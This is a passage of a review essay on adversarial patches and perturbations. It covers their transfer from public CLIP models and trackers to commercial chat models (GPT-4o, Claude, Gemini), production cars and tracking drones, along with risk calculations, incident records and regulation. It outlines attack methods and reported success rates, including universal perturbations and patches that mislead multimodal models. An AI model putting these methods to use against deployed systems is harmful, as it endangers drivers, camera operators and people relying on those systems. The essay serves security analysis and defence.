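*IAP* provides some evidence on how patches transfer between models that share a design but not weights. It tested patches made on four classifiers against six others from the SqueezeNet, ResNet and VGG families. Transfer depended on how similar the two architectures were and on their relative size. The patches are almost invisible, so they cannot have caused the errors just by covering the object. However, each patch was made for a single picture, and all the classifiers were trained on ImageNet. The finding also helps only an attacker who knows something about the target.

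### Attacks on commercial models through open encoders

Much of the recent work uses CLIP, a type of public model trained to match pictures with captions. Because CLIP gives pictures and words comparable features, an attacker can state a goal in words and adjust a picture until its features resemble those of the words.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single public CLIP model to make universal perturbations that push many different pictures towards a chosen category. The highest success rates they report are 84% on image search services such as Google's and Baidu's, and 80% on chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, without querying any of them beforehand. The attack changes the whole picture, so it suits uploaded files but not posters. Starting a query-based attack from one of these perturbations also cut the number of queries it needed by up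 to 80%.

When a perturbation made on CLIP fools a commercial service, that is only weak evidence that the service contains CLIP or something close to it. Xu and colleagues also attacked 85 other models, and stress that their method works on models unrelated to CLIP. It reached 85% on ImageNet classifiers. The perturbation may simply contain features of the chosen category that many well-trained models recognise.

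*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) goes further by selecting suitable models at each step from a large pool of CLIP models. Transfer improved as the pool grew. The project also published ready-made universal perturbations for testing robustness, so a product's maker, or anyone else, can now run such a test without designing an attack, though again only by altering whole pictures.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to patches in *PhysPatch*. They used three public CLIP models to make patches, each covering about 1% of the picture, and added them to 992 photographs of road scenes that contained no stop sign. They then asked general-purpose chat models to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged the answer close enough to a description of a stop sign.

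The researchers also printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them with a phone. The table shows results for the four models they tested both ways.

| Model | 992 photographs, digital | Ten scenes, digital | Ten scenes, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 (open weights) | 37.2% | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 2 | 1 |

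No model described a stop sign in the unaltered photographs, and two earlier patch methods succeeded on GPT-4o in under 2% of cases, so the effect came from these particular patches. When the researchers asked what the car should do next, the patches influenced GPT-4o's choice in 37.4% of cases. A patch-detection defence reduced the success rate on GPT-4o's descriptions from 40.3% to 16.8%.

The printed results are much less certain. The patches succeeded in two of ten scenes, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Guo and colleagues made a separate patch for each scene, so the patches are not universal. They also found that the patches partly resemble the target object. Testing a small ordinary picture of a stop sign would have shown how much this resemblance contributed. GPT-4o may have been slightly easier to attack because it also chose where to place the patches.

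The PhysPatch experiments also resemble real driving less than the paper's full title suggests. Guo and colleagues did not test the patches against a vehicle, and they left out models specialised for driving because they considered those models too closely fitted to particular datasets. They apply the term autonomous driving system to a chat model answering questions about a photograph. All the chat models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

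Guo and colleagues say that multimodal models inherit weaknesses from their vision backbones, but their own figures give this only limited support. LLaVA, an open model that uses a CLIP encoder, described a stop sign in 38.4% of cases, slightly less often than GPT-4o, whose encoder OpenAI has not published. If inheritance from CLIP were the main cause, LLaVA should probably have been the easiest to fool. The comparison is only suggestive, because LLaVA's encoder is not one of the three the researchers used as surrogates.

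### A patterned umbrella against tracking drones

The best evidence that a universal patch made on a public model can work on closed products comes from person-following drones. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas, which the person being followed opens and points at the drone. Many of these drones maintain their distance by keeping the tracker's box around the person the same size in the image. The pattern makes the tracker draw a much smaller box, so the drone flies closer, as if the person had moved away.

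The researchers made their patterns using public trackers and then tested the umbrellas on three commercial drones. Only one umbrella worked, but it worked on all three drones. The table shows its results from ten flights per drone.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 6 flights and within 6 m in 3; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 6 flights |
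| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 8 flights |

A person can catch the drone with a net gun from 9 metres away, as the team demonstrated. A recording of the DJI Mini 4 Pro's screen showed the box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, so the pattern, not an unrelated fault, drew the drone in. Each drone made only ten flights, so the rates are uncertain. Eight crashes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%.

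The patterns are universal in that they don't depend on one person or place. In digital tests on public trackers, a related version of the design succeeded in 54% of cases on average with people and places from its training videos, and in 34% when both were new. These tests used the attacked trackers' own weights.

It is much less clear that the umbrella worked because the drones contain a public tracker. The successful pattern was made on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, while the patterns made on versions of SiamRPN, an older tracker, all failed. Xie and colleagues describe MixFormer as computationally demanding and SiamRPN as efficient, so if a small drone contained one of the two, SiamRPN would be the more natural guess. The researchers treated the drones as black boxes and do not claim to know which trackers the drones run.

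The most successful pattern worked in 18% of cases on average against the other public trackers. The researchers' explanation is that it looks like a standing person, which many trackers might follow, and that patterns made on transformers tend to transfer better.

Given the resemblance, an ordinary picture of a person might have worked too. In the digital tests on MixFormer, an umbrella printed with a photograph of the tracked person succeeded in 46% of cases, compared with 42% for the human-shaped pattern. The photograph did much worse when the person and place changed, but Xie and colleagues do not report testing it on the commercial drones. The failed umbrellas show that a patterned umbrella is not enough by itself, but they don't show that the optimisation was necessary.

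Who counts as the attacker also varies more here than with road signs. UC Irvine, where the team works, says police and border agencies are adopting tracking drones and criminals use them for stalking, so the person with the umbrella could be avoiding the police or a stalker. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

### Which closed products contain public models?

The experiments with known backbones show that models can inherit dangerous weaknesses from them, but the results matter for a particular product only if it contains a public model. Arakelyan and colleagues call public backbones the most common and efficient solution for researchers and engineers, but they offer this as background and do not count products. Zhou and colleagues mention that companies such as OpenAI and Clarifai deploy pretrained encoders as commercial services, but this doesn't show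 what a given camera or car runs either.

Openpilot's weights are public, so an attacker does not need to assume that it shares a backbone with another public model. For closed products, most of the evidence of sharing is indirect and comes from a public model's popularity, as with Weckert's shirt, or from an attack's success, as with the masks that worked on Face++. noRecognition reportedly took a person detector from camera firmware, which would be better evidence, but finding a model in a product does not show where its maker got it.

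Better evidence that a product uses a public model can come from its open-source licence notices, which can name the software inside, although they may not reveal whether the maker kept the public weights. Anyone who has extracted the weights can also compare them with public releases layer by layer, and a close match would be hard to explain unless the product's model came from that release. A successful attack is much weaker evidence, since adversarial patterns also transfer between unrelated models. Arakelyan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example will fool an unseen model.

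An attacker who can query the target may not need to identify its backbone, because BASES, a method from Cai and colleagues, uses the target's outputs to find useful surrogates. Keeping the backbone secret therefore protects an online service less than it protects a car.

Nearly all the patches that Wang and colleagues made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN failed on production cars, which is evidence against a simple version of the shared-backbone argument. If the carmakers had made only light changes to these detectors, the patches should have worked more often, at least on the car that did not keep signs in memory. The two successes on Car 2 do not suggest that its detector shares an origin with either surrogate, because one came from each.

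The cars may still contain a public model despite these failures. A carmaker could have started from public weights and retrained all of them on its own road footage. Arakelyan and colleagues' results suggest that this would make attacks from an ordinary surrogate much weaker. The carmaker could also have used a public backbone that Wang and colleagues did not try.

Companies that add a few layers to a public backbone without changing the rest are probably the most exposed to inherited weaknesses. This approach saves the most money and data, so it may appeal most to small makers of cameras and shop systems, whose products few researchers have tested. These companies know which backbone they used, so they can run a backbone attack on their own product before selling it and check whether retraining more of the model would help.

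## Does a low average success rate mean a low risk?

Printed patches fooled production cars in only 6.67% of runs, which makes the danger sound small. But a success rate is only one part of a risk. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, multiply the probability of an attack by its cost. One patch can affect many cars or people, so it helps to use four terms instead of two:

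$$R = N\times E\times s\times H$$

*R* is the harm to expect in a year.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of patches that people put up or wear | Incident records, which contain almost nothing |
| *E* | Number of cars or cameras that meet each patch | Traffic counts, and how long a patch stays in place |
| *s* | Chance that the patch changes what such a product shows or does | Transfer rates, if they describe the whole product |
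| *H* | Average harm when it does | Simulations and studies of drivers |

Transfer rates help estimate only *s*, and a rate measured on single frames does not give *s* directly. The other terms can easily matter more. Suppose that 10,000 cars pass a patched stop sign before anyone cleans it, and that the patch works on 5% of them, or 500 cars. A face patch that works half the time and that an attacker uses once has an expected 0.5 successes, a thousand times fewer. Yet the face patch may give the attacker access to someone's bank account, while most of the 500 drivers will see the stop sign themselves. This invented example shows that ranking attacks by success rate can put them in the wrong order.

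The terms also affect one another. A low *s* should reduce *N* by discouraging attackers, but only if they know the rate is low. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier worries that people will mistakenly rely on such clothes. A protester who trusts a patterned shirt is harmed when the pattern fails, so a low success rate raises the protester's risk.

### Which average matters to which attacker?

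The car tests by Wang and colleagues give quite different percentages depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of a patch and a sign-reading function | 2 of 30 | 6.67% |
| Patches that fooled at least one function | 2 of 12 | 17% |
| Functions that at least one patch fooled | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Cars that at least one patch fooled | 1 of 4 | 25% |
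| Cars with a stop-sign reader that at least one patch fooled | 1 of 2 | 50% |

All five rows describe the same 90 drives. The first row applies to an attacker who makes one patch and uses it on a car without testing it first. The third and fourth rows apply to an attacker who tries every patch and keeps the best. Those two rows are also much less certain, because a result of one car in four is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

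Trying several patches helps most when their successes are independent. If each of *k* patches has a chance *q* of working on a given function, then

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

The researchers tried six patches on each function in the car tests. With *q* at 6.67%, the formula gives a 34% chance that at least one patch fools a given function, or an expected 1.7 of the five functions. They fooled only one, because both working patches worked on the stop-sign reader in Car 2. With so few functions, this could be chance. It would also be expected if several patches work on some products and almost none work on others. By the formula, 20 patches would give a 75% chance of success, but they would not help against a product that resists all of them. An attacker might then gain more by looking for a weaker target than by making more patches.

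To choose the best patch, an attacker needs a way to test them, such as a rented car of the same model, a camera of the same make or an account with the service. Without one, someone with six patches for Car 2's stop-sign reader would have to pick blindly, with a one in three chance of picking a good one. An attacker can choose the weakest target only if any victim will do. A shoplifter can go to whichever shop has the checkout that is easiest to fool, and someone who wants to embarrass the car industry can film whichever car fails. But a person who wants to avoid the camera outside their own home can't choose a different camera.

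An attacker who knows the make of the camera can buy one and test patterns on it. How those patterns do on other products doesn't matter to them, so a low average success rate across products is little reassurance to the camera's operator. If the attacker doesn't know the make, they have to guess, and the average is then relevant.

Someone who wants to affect all passing cars faces a different sum. The patch meets whatever mix of models the traffic contains, so its overall success rate is

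$$s=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of passing cars that are model *i* and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the patch's success rate on that model. If Car 2's model made up 3% of the traffic and a patch worked perfectly on it but on nothing else, *s* would be 3%. The attacker could test for months on a rented Car 2 without raising that figure. Here a low average does protect most drivers. It protects the owners of Car 2 not at all, and on a road with 10,000 cars a day there would be 300 of them.

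The same 3% could also come from a patch that fools every model 3% of the time. The expected number of affected cars is the same, but the two cases call for different responses. An attacker could reliably repeat a failure confined to one manufacturer's model, but that manufacturer could fix it with an update. Failures spread across every model would look like ordinary unreliability, and no single company could fix them.

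### Is there any record of harm?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no evidence of attacks that used adversarial examples. The entries that look most relevant concern research. *Incident 159* covers the Tencent team's work on the Tesla, and the database's editors have since downgraded it to an "issue" because it does not meet their criteria for an incident. Two press reports in the database, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) and Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021), also describe experiments.

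MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It labels 23 of the first 30 cases as exercises and seven as incidents, and none of the seven incidents involved an adversarial pattern. The only printed patch among the 30 was made by MITRE's own red team, a group that attacks systems with permission. The team built a substitute model from public data and used it to make a patch that caused a commercial face-identification service to report the wrong person. MITRE gives no success rate or number of trials, so the case adds little to other groups' tests of face patches.

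Two of the seven incidents involved fooling face recognition. In China, two people hijacked the camera feed of a tax office's face-recognition check and collected $77 million through fake invoices. Raff and colleagues say the fraudsters animated stolen photographs with deepfakes. In California, a man photographed himself in wigs, obtained forged driving licences with those photographs and wore the matching wig in the selfie he sent to the identity service ID.me. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims, received at least $3.4 million and went to prison.

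Regulators' investigations tell a similar story so far. Nothing suggests that patches played a part in the openpilot crashes, for example.

The more likely people are to notice and report an attack, the more reassuring it is that public databases contain none. Suppose that 30 harmful attacks had happened. If each had a one in ten chance of reaching a public database, the chance of finding none there would be about 4%. If each had a one in a thousand chance, it would be about 97%.

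Crashes probably belong nearer the first case. Investigators visit the scene of a serious crash, and a strange sticker would still be on the sign, so the lack of reports is fair evidence that patches have not caused many serious crashes. It is much weaker evidence about cameras, because a detector that misses a person or a car usually creates no alert or log entry for the operator to investigate. People who succeed also have good reason to keep quiet. Attacks that make a false object appear should be easier to notice, since a driver may wonder why the dashboard shows a sign that isn't there, but many drivers would blame a faulty car. The search by Apruzzese and colleagues is also nearly four years old, and much of the interest in patterned clothing and car wraps is more recent.

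The clearest real use of visual patterns against machines comes from war. In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as an example of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Some missiles compare images from their sensors with stored images of their targets, and Ukraine had recently begun to use such weapons. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on the tarmac, a crude appearing attack.

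Nobody outside the two armies knows how well the tyres on Russia's bombers work. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires to Protect Its Bombers From Attack* calls them cheap and improvised and their effect unknown, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never explained them. Ukrainian drones destroyed at least four bombers at another base in June 2025, as The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes, but SlashGear argues that tyres could not have helped against that kind of attack. The tyres show that people with a lot at stake will alter an object's appearance to defeat a machine, and as far as anyone knows, they did so without using an optimiser to design the change.

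### Why would an attacker bother with a patch?

Wigs and tyres illustrate a general argument against worrying about patches, which is that attackers will use the easiest method that gets the result they want. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it, turn it round or remove it. That works on every car and on human drivers too, whereas the best patch in the car tests worked on one model. Someone who wants to avoid a camera can wear a hood. Raff and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where forging a patient's record is much easier than altering a scan so that software misreads it.

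Apruzzese and colleagues studied attempts to evade detectors of phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. A security company gave them about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the others, the researchers examined a few closely and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the team that needed the fewest queries, 320, submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team, which needed 608, submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of an attack's cost, because skilled people's time is expensive. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money.

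The same argument has been made outside computer vision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects intruders on computer networks, and adds that outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or easily query it.

But the evidence is mostly about websites, email and networks, where an attacker can try again a minute later for free. It shows that attackers prefer simple methods, but they might still use a pattern someone else had already made. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can also find weaknesses by trial and error, without gradients. McAfee found its strip of tape by trial and error.

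A patch can also leave humans unaffected, which a hood or a missing sign cannot. The next driver will notice that a stop sign has gone and may report it, but a sign with a few stickers still looks like a stop sign, and a poster can pass for street art. This matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, or who wants one company's cars to look bad. A police officer can still read a number plate with a patterned surround, but not one covered by a bag. Many current designs lose this advantage because they are garish. Raff and colleagues say that a patterned sticker for hats makes it obvious to everyone that the wearer is trying to hide. That objection seems to me hard to answer for clothing, where plain alternatives exist.

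Patches are also easy to copy. If a design costs *F* to develop and each print costs *c*, then *n* uses cost *F*/*n* + *c* each. For one use, *F* dominates and the simple method is usually cheaper. For a thousand uses by people who downloaded the file, *F* adds little to the cost of each. ATLAS contains a close parallel from outside computer vision. Skilled researchers at Skylight Cyber found a single string of text that anyone could then add to a malicious file to hide it from Cylance's antivirus product.

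The longer a design keeps working, the larger *n* can grow. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model every three months so that old attacks expire. Moore describes a military user who needs six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on them, while the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. The side that can change faster has the advantage. A cloud service can probably retrain its model faster than most attackers can redesign and reprint a patch, but a car can't be updated that quickly if its owner rarely installs updates.

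The development cost *F* is falling too. Programs such as the one behind noRecognition now produce and test patterns with little human effort, and HEART's *Patch Attack* documents a ready-made patch attack in a library for testing robustness. The phishing contest measured the cost of experts working by hand, and that comparison will favour simple methods less as software takes over more of the work. Covering a stop sign will still cost almost nothing, so cheaper patches matter mainly to people who need the sign, the plate or the face to remain visible to humans.

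### What are makers and regulators doing?

Researchers now routinely tell manufacturers about a weakness before they publish it, but what the manufacturers do next is seldom public.

Raff and colleagues advise most companies against training a robust model, meaning one that adversarial inputs rarely fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They calculate when the trade is worth making. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *c<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>n</sub>* the costs of an error caused by an attack and of a normal error. When attacks are rare, their model implies that a company should accept a loss of accuracy of at most about

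$$z \approx A\,p\,\frac{c_a}{c_n}$$

If both kinds of error do equal harm and 1% of inputs are attacks, the lowest acceptable accuracy for a model that starts at 95% is 94.05%. For road signs, the share of inputs that are attacks must be far smaller. If one sign in a million carried a patch, and an error on it did a thousand times as much harm as a normal error, the acceptable loss of accuracy would be about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so weak transfer would reduce the acceptable loss further.

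That advice has an exception for models shipped to customers, as in cars, phones and many cameras. Raff and colleagues rate attacks by someone who has the weights as impractical against a typical company. But they find that robust models are most useful after a data theft or when a company ships its model to customers, because a determined customer can take the product apart to get the weights.

They also recommend cheaper measures, such as checking a random sample of the model's outputs by hand. If a company checks 3,000 outputs and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all outputs. To find attacks that hide people from a detector, though, the company would have to sample the raw video, because a sample of detections can't include a person the detector missed.

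Wang and colleagues point out that in a car that remembers signs, a defence against hiding attacks needs to work only once during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout. False signs also had the highest success rate on production cars, so defending against them seems the better use of money.

In July 2026 MITRE added guidance on red teaming to ATLAS. The guidance advises companies to attack their own systems regularly, both physically and digitally, and to measure the effect on the whole product as well as on the model. It also advises retesting after each fix and whenever the system changes. For a carmaker, this would mean driving past printed patches with every major software version. The guidance is voluntary, and companies that follow it do not have to publish the results.

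Binding rules are less specific. UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to identify and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, but it sets no test for adversarial patches. The United States does not apply it, though voluntary guidance from its road-safety regulator in 2022 lists altered road signs among the risks carmakers should consider. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to withstand attacks that include adversarial examples, and phases this in over several years. It counts remote face identification as high-risk but leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation. A carmaker can therefore satisfy these rules without telling buyers how its sign reader performed against a patch.
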